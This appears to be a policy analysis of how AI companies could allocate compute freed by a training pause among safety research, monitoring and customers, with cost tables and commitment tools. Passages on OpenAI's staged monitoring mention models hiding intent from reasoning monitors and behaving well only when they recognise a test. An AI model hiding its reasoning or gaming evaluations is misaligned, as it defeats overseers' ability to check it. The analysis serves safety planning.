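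OpenAI's August statement includes no comparable figures for staff. Its rule about moving safety workloads first is evidence only about the order in which research workloads get access to secure chips.

### Who can check

Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for the training run or will see the day it starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security is good enough to proceed. Tech Trenches still concludes that the company did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That seems right, since Anthropic disclosed the postponement to investors on October 26, five weeks before Amodei's essay, when inventing it would have been dangerous and gained the company little.

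A commenter called Archimedes, replying to StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would now spend the time and compute on the later stages of their training. In that case the delay would be part of a normal cycle. Another commenter replied that someone inside the company would expose a deception. But Anthropic promised only to delay a pretraining run, so it could use all the freed chips for RL training, or for customers, without breaking its promise, and an employee would have no deception to expose.

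Embedded evaluators are Amodei's main answer to the problem of trust. In the September essay, he called them the key to verifying any commitment on pacing and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. They would have access similar to an employee's, check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators.

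An evaluator with access to the scheduler's records could probably establish quickly when Anthropic had reserved chips for the run, when it cancelled the reservation and which jobs ran instead. There is some precedent for giving evaluators access to sensitive internal information. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, then estimated that the company was improving its models at certain well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI.

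However, thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Records of chip use are likely to be among the more sensitive documents, since a rival could use them to work out how large the next model will be. Also, as Amodei describes the job, evaluators check whether a company keeps its commitments, and Anthropic made none about the freed chips when it announced the delay. Evaluators could therefore confirm that the training run started in January and still have no reason to report how the chips were used in December.

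After Anthropic's August statement, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. He also wanted companies to use the extra time to set up serious preventive controls. Both requests require outsiders to know more than when a run resumes.

### The figures that would settle it

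A company could answer most of these questions by publishing the share of its chip time that went to each use, week by week, before, during and after a pause. The uses would have to include pretraining, RL training, other capability research, safety compute, paid serving, free serving, leasing and idle time.

The company would also need to publish what it had planned to do with its chips. The week before a pause is a reasonable guide to what the chips would otherwise have done if the pause interrupts a run already under way, but it can be badly misleading if the pause postpones a run that has not started. In an invented example, a company has 100 units of chip time in the week before the pause and 110 in the first week of the pause, because a supplier has delivered more chips.

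| Use of chip time | Week before | Planned first week | Actual first week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagship pretraining | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Other training and capability research | 50 | 33 | 45 |
| Safety compute | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Serving | 46 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 100 | 110 | 110 |

Capability research has five fewer units than the week before, so the company appears to be slowing down. Compared with the plan, however, the pause freed 25 units, of which 12 went to capability research, 12 to customers and one to safety. The company could truthfully announce that safety compute had risen by 25% in a week, even though safety received 4% of the freed compute.

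The plan has to date from before the decision to pause, or the company could adjust it to make the result look better. An embedded evaluator could confirm the date from the scheduler without publishing the plan. The company would also have to state how it counts work that fits more than one category. For example, monitoring an RL run could count as safety or training, and a large monitoring system could sharply increase safety compute even if alignment researchers received none of it.

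Totals matter as well as shares, because if new chips arrive during a pause, safety researchers can get more compute than before even as their share falls. Purchases of short-term compute should appear separately, to show whether freed chips replaced any of them. Figures for the weeks after the pause would show whether safety researchers kept their extra capacity or lost it as soon as the postponed run began.

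The companies can already measure at least some of this. Anthropic calculated safety's share of its AI research compute for a sample week in July. Repeating that calculation for a week in October, one in December and one in February would be a modest start, though it would leave out serving. Companies have a real competitive reason not to publish the full weekly figures immediately, but a delay of several months would remove much of the problem. OpenAI has promised to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well its models predict text, even though the numbers are commercially sensitive. A breakdown of chip time from a pause that ended months ago would probably help rivals less.

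## What each use of the freed compute does for safety

Anthropic reported that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). This work included alignment, evaluations and interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. At Anthropic's first-half rate of spending, 6% is about $82 million of chip time every six weeks. The $0.52 billion assumed earlier for the delayed run is more than six times that, so even a small part of it would make a big difference to safety researchers.

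The 6% figure depends on how Anthropic sorted its projects. When work advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, and it calls the figure conservative for that reason, Soni reports for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. A stricter definition of safety work could make the figure smaller. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) defines capability research to include any work with more than a minimal positive effect on capabilities. A project that is mainly about safety but also makes models somewhat better could be safety work under Anthropic's definition and capability research under Dean and Larsen's. An auditor can count chip-hours, and Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the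 speed of AI development*, but deciding what the chip-hours were for takes judgement.

Safety's share of research compute can also rise without any extra safety work. If the postponed run would have taken a quarter of all Anthropic's compute, it would have taken about 38% of the research compute. Moving those chips to serving customers while leaving the safety projects unchanged would raise safety's share from 6% to nearly 10%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company expects its figures to shift if AI companies coordinate on slowing down, but a higher percentage alone would be weak evidence of more safety research.

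Safety's share of the research that AI agents carry out was 12%. This share may look larger because the total leaves out large pretraining runs, which use many chips but few agents.

OpenAI's figure of roughly 20% is the compute used for monitoring relative to the inference it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company did not say what share of its total compute it monitors. If OpenAI monitored 30 units of inference for every 100 units of research compute, monitoring would use another six units, about as much as Anthropic's whole safety share. Counting monitoring as safety can therefore double a company's reported safety share.

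*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* compares OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by what they publish. It collected the titles and dates of their research, used a Gemini model to estimate from each title whether the work was about safety, and fitted a curve to each company's results over time. Publications are a poor guide to compute, since a short theoretical paper counts as much as an experiment on thousands of chips, and companies keep much of their capability research secret. The comparison with DeepMind is especially unreliable because DeepMind's papers came from a publication index, while the other companies' work came from their websites.

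### What more compute can buy

With more chips, researchers can train several versions of a model and compare them. To learn whether a training method reduces cheating, they train one version with the method and one without, then give both the same tests. Training involves chance, so two versions trained the same way can behave differently, and researchers have to repeat each training run before they can credit the method with a difference. Comparing four methods with three runs of each takes 12 runs. At an invented price of $2 million a run, that costs $24 million, nearly a third of the value of the chip time Anthropic's safety researchers would normally have in six weeks. Researchers could use freed compute to repeat Anthropic's experiment with cheatable RL environments on other models, or with fewer flawed environments.

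Some alignment work happens inside large training runs. OpenAI now applies its main alignment techniques at more stages of RL training for its most capable models. It is improving reward models (the models that score attempts) so that they detect unsafe behaviour better, and training models to be more honest about their actions and limitations. When a company pauses such a run, it also pauses this work, and its researchers have to test the same techniques on smaller runs.

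Interpretability researchers run a model on a large amount of text, record its internal activity, and train a second, simpler model to break that activity into patterns that people can recognise. If one layer produces 10,000 numbers for each token, recording that layer over a billion tokens takes 20 terabytes at two bytes per number, and a large model may have 100 layers. More chips let researchers cover more layers and rarer subjects, but somebody still has to work out what the patterns mean.

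Larger evaluations are a simple way to use extra chips, because rare behaviour takes many attempts to find. If a model does something with probability *p* on each attempt, a tester needs about 3/*p* attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Anthropic's monitors blocked about one in 47,000 decisions by its research and engineering agents in August. At that rate, a tester would need about 141,000 decisions. For an 80% chance of detecting that a new training method had halved the rate, the tester would need about 2.2 million decisions from each version of the model.

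Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions that month, so in ordinary use they make 2.2 million in under two hours. Tests are harder to scale up because researchers have to build realistic situations in which a model might misbehave. Running the same few situations millions of times mostly makes the results for those situations more precise.

AI agents doing alignment research could use far more compute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and argues that such a system could also work on safety and alignment. Agents need only compute, for inference and for their experiments, so a company can add thousands of them during a pause without hiring anyone.

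The evidence that agents speed up research is stronger for capabilities than for alignment. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi reports that METR estimates progress at Anthropic has about doubled in speed, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. He says METR cautiously attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Capability researchers can test an idea by training a model and checking its scores. Alignment researchers often lack a score they can trust as much, because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic told investors this possibility significantly limits its ability to assess how safe its models are. Thousands of agents can produce a lot of alignment research without making it clear how much of it is right.

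### How monitoring uses 20% more compute

OpenAI's monitoring system works in stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

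An example with invented numbers shows how the stages can add up to 20%.

| Stage | Share of activity it reads | Compute used, relative to the activity it reads | Added cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detectors | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| First investigator | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Second investigator | 0.5% | 1,000% | 5% |

A company with spare chips could send 20% of the activity to the first investigator instead of 10%, which would raise the total compute overhead to 30%. This would catch some misbehaviour that the detectors had rated only slightly suspicious, but it would also send the investigator many more false alarms.

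Monitoring could use a substantial part of the freed compute, but not all of it. Even if all of Anthropic's research compute were inference that needed monitoring, a 20% overhead would cost about $0.27 billion over six weeks, roughly half the value of the compute the delayed run is assumed to free. A pause in RL training also leaves less activity to monitor, just when more chips are available. Checking old transcripts suits temporary capacity better, because a company can stop when the postponed run needs the chips. It could run its newest monitor on months of transcripts to look for misbehaviour that earlier monitors missed.

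More monitoring of a model's written reasoning won't help if the model leaves out the important part. In earlier research, OpenAI found that this monitoring "does not eliminate all misbehavior and can cause a model to hide its intent", according to The Next Web. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also said that a model's reasoning isn't always an accurate picture of its motives.

### Why safety research can run out of uses for chips

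People have to review the serious cases that monitors flag. Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring flags one or two transcripts per thousand, and about 50 high-priority cases a week reach human reviewers, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. If Anthropic monitored ten times as many transcripts and found serious cases at the same rate, reviewers would get 500 a week. At half a day per case, that would take 50 full-time reviewers instead of five. Anthropic can add the chips in days, but finding and training 45 more people who understand the systems well enough could take longer than the pause.

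Extra compute also has limited benefits for safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that compute is an imperfect measure of its investment in safety because some of the work depends more on human expertise. Safety research also usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. Wang and Soni report that the prospectus describes safety work as "resource-intensive" and says the company has to divide limited funds between compute, expensive AI talent and safety. A pause frees chips that are already paid for but doesn't make talent less scarce.

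AI agents relieve this shortage only partly. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. If agents run ten times as many experiments, those people must either check ten times as many results or let other agents check them. Letting agents check results is risky in alignment research, since the agents may share the faults the researchers are trying to find.

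How useful the freed chips are for safety research also depends on where they are. The researchers whose Astra workloads OpenAI put on hold in August needed a secure place to run the model more than they needed extra chips. Experiments on the most dangerous models may be the most informative, but they also need the strictest protection. If the freed chips are in an ordinary cluster, safety researchers may be able to use them only for weaker models until engineers finish the security work.

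Safety work can also make AI more capable. A reward model that detects cheating more reliably makes RL training both safer and more effective, because the model being trained is less able to earn a high score without doing the task. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, conclude that the boundary between safety and capabilities work is too fuzzy for any classification to measure an activity's effect on capabilities. When in doubt, they would rather count harmless work as capability research than allow harmful work.

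In its modelling, AI Futures Project assumed that giving 25% of a company's compute to safety research would advance capabilities as much as giving another 5% to capability research. At that rate, $0.52 billion of safety research would advance capabilities as much as about $0.1 billion of capability research. The true ratio surely varies from project to project. Interpretability work on an old model may barely advance capabilities, while better training for agents could advance them a lot.

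### The case for serving customers

Serving paying customers can help safety just by keeping chips away from capability research. Zvi reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop AI progress at Anthropic from accelerating further, although Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis of bottlenecks from the published report. Capability researchers can probably make good use of any chips they get, so giving them the freed compute is the worst choice for a company that wants its pause to slow AI development.

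Dean and Larsen, who want AI development to slow down, expect most of the chips to go to customers. They use invented percentages to illustrate what a slowdown might look like. Capability research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. About 70% of the compute freed from capability research therefore goes to customers.

Serving also benefits the public. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues argue that if automated research becomes too risky, companies should move resources from the riskiest work to making further automation safer or to spreading the benefits of existing AI faster. Westover and Sheffield value outside access because it spreads both power and information about what the models can do. Outsiders may therefore get more warning of problems if a company serves its models than if it keeps them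 to itself.

Customers can use some of the chips to make other people safer. Epoch AI counted about 2,500 serious software vulnerabilities that notable organisations disclosed in July 2026, roughly five times the monthly record from before Mythos. It was tracking disclosures after Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding software flaws with its models. Finding a flaw doesn't fix it, and attackers can use similar models, but using chips to help defenders find flaws first is safety work, even though the company records it as serving customers.

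If a company is short of cash, paid inference can also keep it solvent and its safety researchers employed. But Anthropic did not need the revenue to get through a six-week delay.

How much serving customers with the freed chips slows AI development depends on how the chips would otherwise have been used. Suppose Anthropic serves its customers with freed chips and rents less short-term capacity. Its supplier can then rent that capacity to another AI company, which may use it for training. Anthropic's capability research has fewer chips, but the industry as a whole may have about as many for capability research as before. Leasing the freed chips to a rival has the same effect more directly, unless the lease forbids training. Idle chips can't speed up anyone's research during the pause, but customers and safety researchers can't use them either.

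### How serving can feed the next model

A programmer who asks Claude to fix a bug usually runs the program afterwards and tells Claude whether it works. The conversation then contains an attempt at a real task and a judgment of the result, which is close to what RL training needs. Dean and Larsen put serving that feeds training in a separate category, even if the company paraphrases the conversations first. In their example, this category uses 2% of the company's compute and other serving uses 19%. If the $0.52 billion of freed chip time were split in the same proportion, about $50 million of it would produce training data as well as answers for users.

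AI Futures Project suggests that companies agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside. It also points out that such a promise may not stop a company from generating data before a pause, storing it, and training on it afterwards. An auditor who looked only at chip use during the pause would find nothing unusual.

Some business customers have contracts under which the AI company keeps no transcripts. That prevents the company from training on their conversations, but makes it harder for an auditor to tell what those customers are doing. Some may be doing AI research themselves. A startup can use Claude to write its training code, or a rival can train its own model on Claude's answers, which is known as distillation. AI Futures Project believes that much of China's progress in AI comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that American companies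 discovered. But a distiller mostly needs access to the model, and may not need the extra capacity that a pause frees. Restricting who can use the model, or how, would probably do more to prevent distillation than serving fewer customers.

Engineers also keep making models cheaper to run. In *The plunging price of thought* (2026), Epoch AI researchers Luke Emberson and David Roodman measured the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, the same performance would cost about a quarter less by the end of a six-week pause. Some of the decline probably comes from new models, and a long pause would slow that part by delaying them. But a company that serves more customers has more to gain from efficiency, and it can later use the improved software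 for its own research agents and RL training.

### Compute overhang

A compute overhang is capacity that builds up during a pause and could make progress unusually fast once the pause ends. AI Futures Project worries about this mainly in long international agreements and considers it less of a problem when one country slows down alone. For the international agreements, it has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" as a deterrent.

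For example, a company might have 100 units of compute and use 66 for capability research. A law then limits capability research to 20% of its compute for a year, while new deliveries double its capacity. At the end of the year, the company has 200 units and uses 40 for capability research. If the limit ends overnight and the company returns to its old proportions, capability research jumps from 40 units to 132, twice as much as before the pause. More efficient software may also let each unit accomplish more. Some of the time gained during the pause could be lost within months, when models are more capable and mistakes more dangerous.

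The new chips arrive whether the company uses them for customers or for safety research, because it signed most of the contracts years earlier. Serving customers adds to the overhang because the revenue can pay for more chips. A six-week pause would add very little, since the cautious estimate of about $1 billion after selling costs is 1.4% of Anthropic's compute commitments for the coming year. If the freed chips kept earning at that rate for a whole year, the effect would be large enough to matter, at about $8.7 billion, or 12% of the commitments.

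But customers can also slow down the restart. If they have signed annual contracts or built products around higher usage limits, the company can't take back all the chips on the first day without breaking promises or losing business. A company that ends a long pause with customers using most of its new capacity may therefore restart training more slowly than one that left the capacity idle, even though it has more money.

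Safety research doesn't prevent an overhang, and the company can move chips from safety to training more easily than it can take them from customers. But the research may make the faster progress after the pause less dangerous. If researchers learn during the pause how to detect a deceptive model, the company can use that method when training resumes, however many chips it has by then.

### How much safety research should get

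Anthropic could split the freed compute between safety research and serving. Suppose each doubling of safety compute over the six weeks is equally valuable. Anthropic's safety researchers would normally have about $82 million of chip time. The first sixth of the $0.52 billion in freed compute doubles that amount, the next third doubles it again, and the remaining half doesn't quite double it a third time. On this assumption, the first $82 million of freed compute given to safety research does more good than the last $270 million.

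If *v* is the value of one doubling and *S* is the amount of safety compute already in use, then

value of the next dollar of safety compute ≈ 1.44 × *v* / *S*

Safety should get the next dollar of chip time as long as this value is higher than the dollar's value in serving. The table assumes that serving is worth $2 per dollar of chip time, which is close to the cautious estimate of Anthropic's marginal revenue after selling costs. The three values for a doubling are invented.

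| Value of doubling safety compute for six weeks | Freed compute for safety | Freed compute for customers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $200 million | $62 million (12%) | $458 million |
| $400 million | $207 million (40%) | $313 million |
| $800 million | $495 million (95%) | $25 million |

If a doubling is worth less than about $114 million, all the freed chips should go to serving. Nobody has a reliable way to measure that value, and people who disagree about how dangerous AI is will choose very different numbers. A company is likely to choose a lower number than the public would, because it receives only part of the benefit. If a doubling is worth $800 million to society as a whole but only $200 million to the company, the company gives safety researchers 12% of the freed chips instead of the 95% they should get.

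Revenue isn't a perfect measure of public benefit either. Customers often value a service at more than they pay for it, so revenue can understate the benefit of serving them. Any help that a use of compute gives to training the next model counts against that use. If a fifth of safety compute acts like capability compute, safety research may contribute more to the next model than serving does under a contract that forbids training on the conversations.

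The formula also assumes that the researchers can use the chips well. In a six-week pause, a safety team might have enough experiments ready to use twice its usual compute but not seven times as much. Giving the team another $82 million of chip time and selling the rest to customers could then be the better choice, even if a doubling is worth $800 million. The company could also offer some chip time to outside researchers, who have their own ideas, although security concerns may prevent them from working with its unreleased models.

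A longer pause gives the company time to remove some of these limits by hiring reviewers, finishing secure clusters and testing whether AI agents produce alignment results that people can trust. The agents may also improve. AI Futures Project argues that extra time is worth more late in AI development, partly because more capable models can help with alignment. A company that could use only a sixth of its freed chips for safety in 2026 might have good uses for half of them in a pause two years later.

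## What companies can commit to before a pause

An AI company can most easily promise freed chips to its safety researchers before a pause begins. At that point the chips are reserved for a future training run, no customer depends on them, and no manager has included their revenue in a forecast. Once the run stops, a product team can point to customers who would pay to use the chips that week. For Anthropic, the cautious estimate of that revenue is perhaps $1.2 billion over six weeks. A safety team can usually offer only an experiment that may not teach the company anything. If the company gives the chips to the product team and raises its usage limits, taking them back later will disappoint customers. The decision made in the first few days can therefore determine how the chips are used for most of the pause.

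A promise made before a pause is only useful if managers can't easily reinterpret it. OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety work, in 2023, and people still disagree about what it meant.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist at the time, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they wrote that the company was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later in the post, they wrote that this compute would be used "over the next four years" to solve superintelligence alignment, with many teams contributing. Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according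 to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power can be read as different amounts. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work, who said nobody ever explained the calculation to the team. The promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the compute in the fourth year.

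A company that has 100 chips in the first year and doubles the number every year would get 1,500 chip-years of work over four years. A chip-year is one chip running for a year.

| Reading of the pledge | Safety compute over four years | Share of all compute used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% of all chips, including later purchases | 300 chip-years | 20% |
| 20% of the original chips in every year | 80 chip-years | 5.3% |
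| 5% of the original chips in every year | 20 chip-years | 1.3% |

The words "secured to date" rule out the first reading, though a casual reader could easily adopt it. They don't make clear whether OpenAI was counting chips it had ordered but not received.

According to six people who spoke to Kahn, the team never got close to 20% under any interpretation of that figure. It received a much smaller share of OpenAI's regular compute budget, which was revised quarterly. Researchers could request extra "flex" capacity between budgets, but executives routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team when requests were refused, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. The team still published research, including experiments in using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious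 ideas.

Most of these people said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and then had to take him back. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work, so the team lost the one leader with enough influence to argue for its chips. Another source said the problems had existed from the beginning. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 members. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to him, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

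That summer, five US senators asked OpenAI what steps it would take to honour the pledge or, if it did not plan to, what percentage of its computing went to safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered that the company would keep its promise over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). That answer meant he did not have to give a percentage.

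OpenAI also told the senators that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company. Altman repeated this on August 1, 2024, in a post promising "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company", which NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* reproduces. The original announcement partly supports him, since OpenAI said in it that it expected many teams to contribute, but the announcement was about controlling superintelligent systems, which is much narrower than safety in general. Altman's post also left out the words "secured to date", which made the promise sound larger than it was.

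OpenAI's 20% figure for monitoring, from August 2026, is a different measure. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* points out that it does not mean a fifth of the company's chips, budget or researchers go to alignment. Altman's wording is broad enough that OpenAI could still count monitoring towards the 2023 pledge.

The pledge was hard to enforce. OpenAI set no unit of measurement and no yearly schedule for the four years ending in July 2027, so in 2024 it could still claim to be on track while putting off most of the compute until the final year. The promise also depended on 16 quarterly budgets, set by executives who had other projects to supply. The announcement included no plan to publish figures and no consequence for falling short. After Sutskever left, nobody on the team was senior enough to insist that OpenAI keep the promise.

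Leike once argued that asking for more chips is much easier than asking colleagues to stop work they are excited about. A training pause provides more chips without interrupting anyone else's experiments, but his team's experience suggests that someone still has to reserve them in advance.

### What the safety frameworks promise

The large AI companies now publish frameworks that set out when they will add safeguards or stop, but these are more specific about models than about chips. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires a halt to development in some circumstances, and Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework ties security and deployment measures to dangerous capabilities. Neither framework sets a share of compute for safety research.

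OpenAI's later statements are mostly about its willingness to slow down. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" and that he expected voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace. He wants governments or auditors to turn frameworks like OpenAI's into mandatory standards. He argued that alignment needed much more progress but did not promise any compute for it.

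Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists the company's public safety goals. The October 19, 2026 version has dated goals for security, investigating misuse, keeping records of AI development inside the company, and policy proposals, but none includes an amount of compute. On the same day, Anthropic retired its main alignment goal while it considered which goals would work best. The postponed pretraining run had been due to start in November, so the latest roadmap before then had no dated goal for alignment research that the freed chips could have served.

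In May, Anthropic moved one of the roadmap's deadlines, for the first phase of two ambitious security projects, from May 15 to September 30 because it wanted the resources for more general security improvements. It explained the change publicly and later reported that it had broadly achieved the goals. The decision was probably sensible, but a compute promise that managers could postpone in the same way would be worth little in a six-week pause.

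Anthropic could make such a promise firmer by putting it in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main voluntary safety policy. Employees can already report suspected violations of that policy anonymously, according to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*. An engineer who saw chips meant for safety work being used to serve customers would then have a clear rule to cite in a report.

### Tools a company can set up in advance

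A company has at least eight ways to protect freed compute for safety, and it can combine them.

| Tool | Who decides | What to measure | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed safety share | Senior executives | Safety chip-hours as a share of the total | OpenAI pledged one in 2023; AI Futures Project proposes a pilot |
| Paused run's chips pass to safety first | Executives in advance, then the scheduler | Chip-hours in the cancelled reservation | Idea only; no known example |
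| List of ready projects | Heads of safety research | Chip-hours of tested experiments | Idea only; no known example |
| Approval for exceptions | Board or trust | Chip-hours diverted from safety | The bodies exist, but have no known role in this |
| Publishing allocations | Senior executives | Share of chip time by use | Anthropic has published a figure for one week |
| Gifts to outside researchers | The company | Chip-hours that outsiders use | Exists on a small scale |
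| Cash reserve | Board and finance chief | Weeks of forgone revenue it covers | Anthropic has the cash, but no known reserve for this |
| Pause clause | The company and its supplier | Payments postponed or chips returned | Idea only; SpaceX's 90-day exit comes closest |

The simplest commitment is to reserve a fixed share of compute for safety research, but this can fail badly in a pause if the share is based on research compute alone. Anthropic's safety work used 6% of research compute, or about $82 million every six weeks. If a pause moves $520 million of chip time from research to customers, 6% of the remaining research compute is only $51 million. The company could keep its commitment and still cut safety research by more than a third. Committing to a share of all compute, or to a minimum number of chip-hours, avoids this. AI Futures Project suggests piloting a safety minimum of roughly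 5% to 20% of all compute. For Anthropic in the first half of 2026, 5% would have been about $104 million every six weeks, a quarter more than its safety researchers were using.

Even a well-calculated share gives safety research no special claim on freed chips, so the company also needs a rule about the reservation itself. When engineers book chips for a pretraining run, they could name safety research as next in line, so that the scheduler passes the chips on automatically if the run is postponed. No executive then has to choose safety over revenue during the pause. Tech Trenches, which is sceptical of voluntary limits at AI companies, argues for this sort of automation in a remark about coding agents: "rules are requests and hooks in code are laws". But managers could order a change to the scheduler, or avoid the rule by booking the run late or for fewer chips than it needs. An evaluator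 could find a change in the scheduler's records, but would find no trace of a booking that nobody made.

Safety researchers also need projects that are ready to run when a pause frees up chips. A useful list of these would give each experiment's question, the type and number of chips, the security it requires, and the person who will check the results. Researchers would test the code on a small scale beforehand. Automated red-teaming, in which AI systems search for ways around a model's safeguards, is a good candidate. Anthropic compared its own system with people it had paid bounties to attack its biological-weapons safeguards. On 24 combinations of question and safeguard, the system beat the best human attempt 23 times and tied once, and it took one or two days, while people had taken weeks or months. The list would go out of date as models change, and researchers may pad it with weak projects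 to secure more chips.

A company could require its board or a trust to approve any exception before the chips move to customers. Anthropic already shares the full version of its roadmap with its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with risk reports every three to six months. Those reports are too infrequent, since a six-week pause could begin and end between two of them. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about models, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Both groups consider whether a model's protections are good enough, which is different from judging a request for chips. Approval can also become a formality if the executives who want the exception supply all the information. Directors would need the scheduler's figures every week, and a refusal to answer would have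 to count as a no.

Publishing allocations lets outsiders see whether the company kept its promise. Without figures, they must rely on statements such as Amodei's in September that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. That may well be true of staff and money, but nobody can check it against chip records. AI Futures Project suggests that companies share their allocations with the public or with third parties, and notes that many already give METR information about risks. It doubts that a company would do this alone, because doing so would be against the company's competitive interest. Allocations are also published after the chips have been used, so publication works mainly by making it more embarrassing to break the next promise.

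AI companies already give away small amounts of chip time. Anthropic gives some researchers free credits to use Claude. OpenAI is providing the evaluation group Apollo Research with "the tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing", as quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

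Credits are worth less to safety researchers than their face value. At Anthropic's average of $6.84 in revenue for each dollar of serving cost, $100 million of credits uses only about $15 million of chip time. Credits also pay only for answers from a finished model, so researchers can use them to test its behaviour but not to train different versions and compare them. Training requires access to the chips themselves, and arranging that securely for outsiders could take longer than six weeks. A company that wants to give away freed compute should therefore have recipients and agreements in place before a pause. It should also let somebody independent choose some of the recipients, because otherwise its critics may get nothing.

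The last two tools reduce the financial pressure to sell. A cash reserve covers the revenue that a company gives up when it keeps chips on safety research. If Anthropic gave safety researchers all the freed compute, it would give up about $1 billion after selling costs, which it can easily afford. A lab losing $2.2 billion every six weeks needs a reserve far more but would find it much harder to build one. The reserve can also be spent before the pause, because managers short of cash will want to use it for something else. To prevent this, the board could require its own approval for every withdrawal.

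A pause clause would change how much a company pays its compute supplier during a pause. Most of Anthropic's large contracts give it no general right to leave, so it would have to negotiate such a clause into new ones. The obvious version lets the company return chips during a pause and stop paying for them. This saves money but leaves safety researchers without those chips, and the supplier may rent them to a rival that is still training. A version that lets the company keep the chips and pay later is better for safety. If Anthropic postponed a payment of $0.52 billion for five years at 8% interest, it would owe about $0.76 billion. Suppliers that have to repay their own lenders might refuse or want a higher rate. They would also need a strict definition of a pause, because otherwise a company with weak sales could announce one to delay its payments.

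### One rule over six weeks

Suppose Anthropic had adopted the following rule before its delay:

- The paused run's whole reservation passes to safety research on the day the run would have started.
- Every week, the heads of safety research claim the chips they can use for projects on the ready list. Approved outside researchers choose next.
- Customers get the rest for one week at a time. Capability research gets none.
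- For every two chip-hours that safety researchers pass on to customers, the company owes them one after the pause.
- Safety research keeps its ordinary compute throughout.

If the run is the size assumed earlier, the reservation is worth about $87 million a week. The table tracks the reserved chip time through the pause, in millions of dollars, using an invented split among uses.

| Week | Safety research | Outside researchers | Customers | Idle during changeover |
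| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15 | 0 | 30 | 42 |
| 2 | 25 | 3 | 59 | 0 |
| 3 | 35 | 5 | 47 | 0 |
| 4 | 40 | 5 | 42 | 0 |
| 5 | 40 | 5 | 42 | 0 |
| 6 | 25 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
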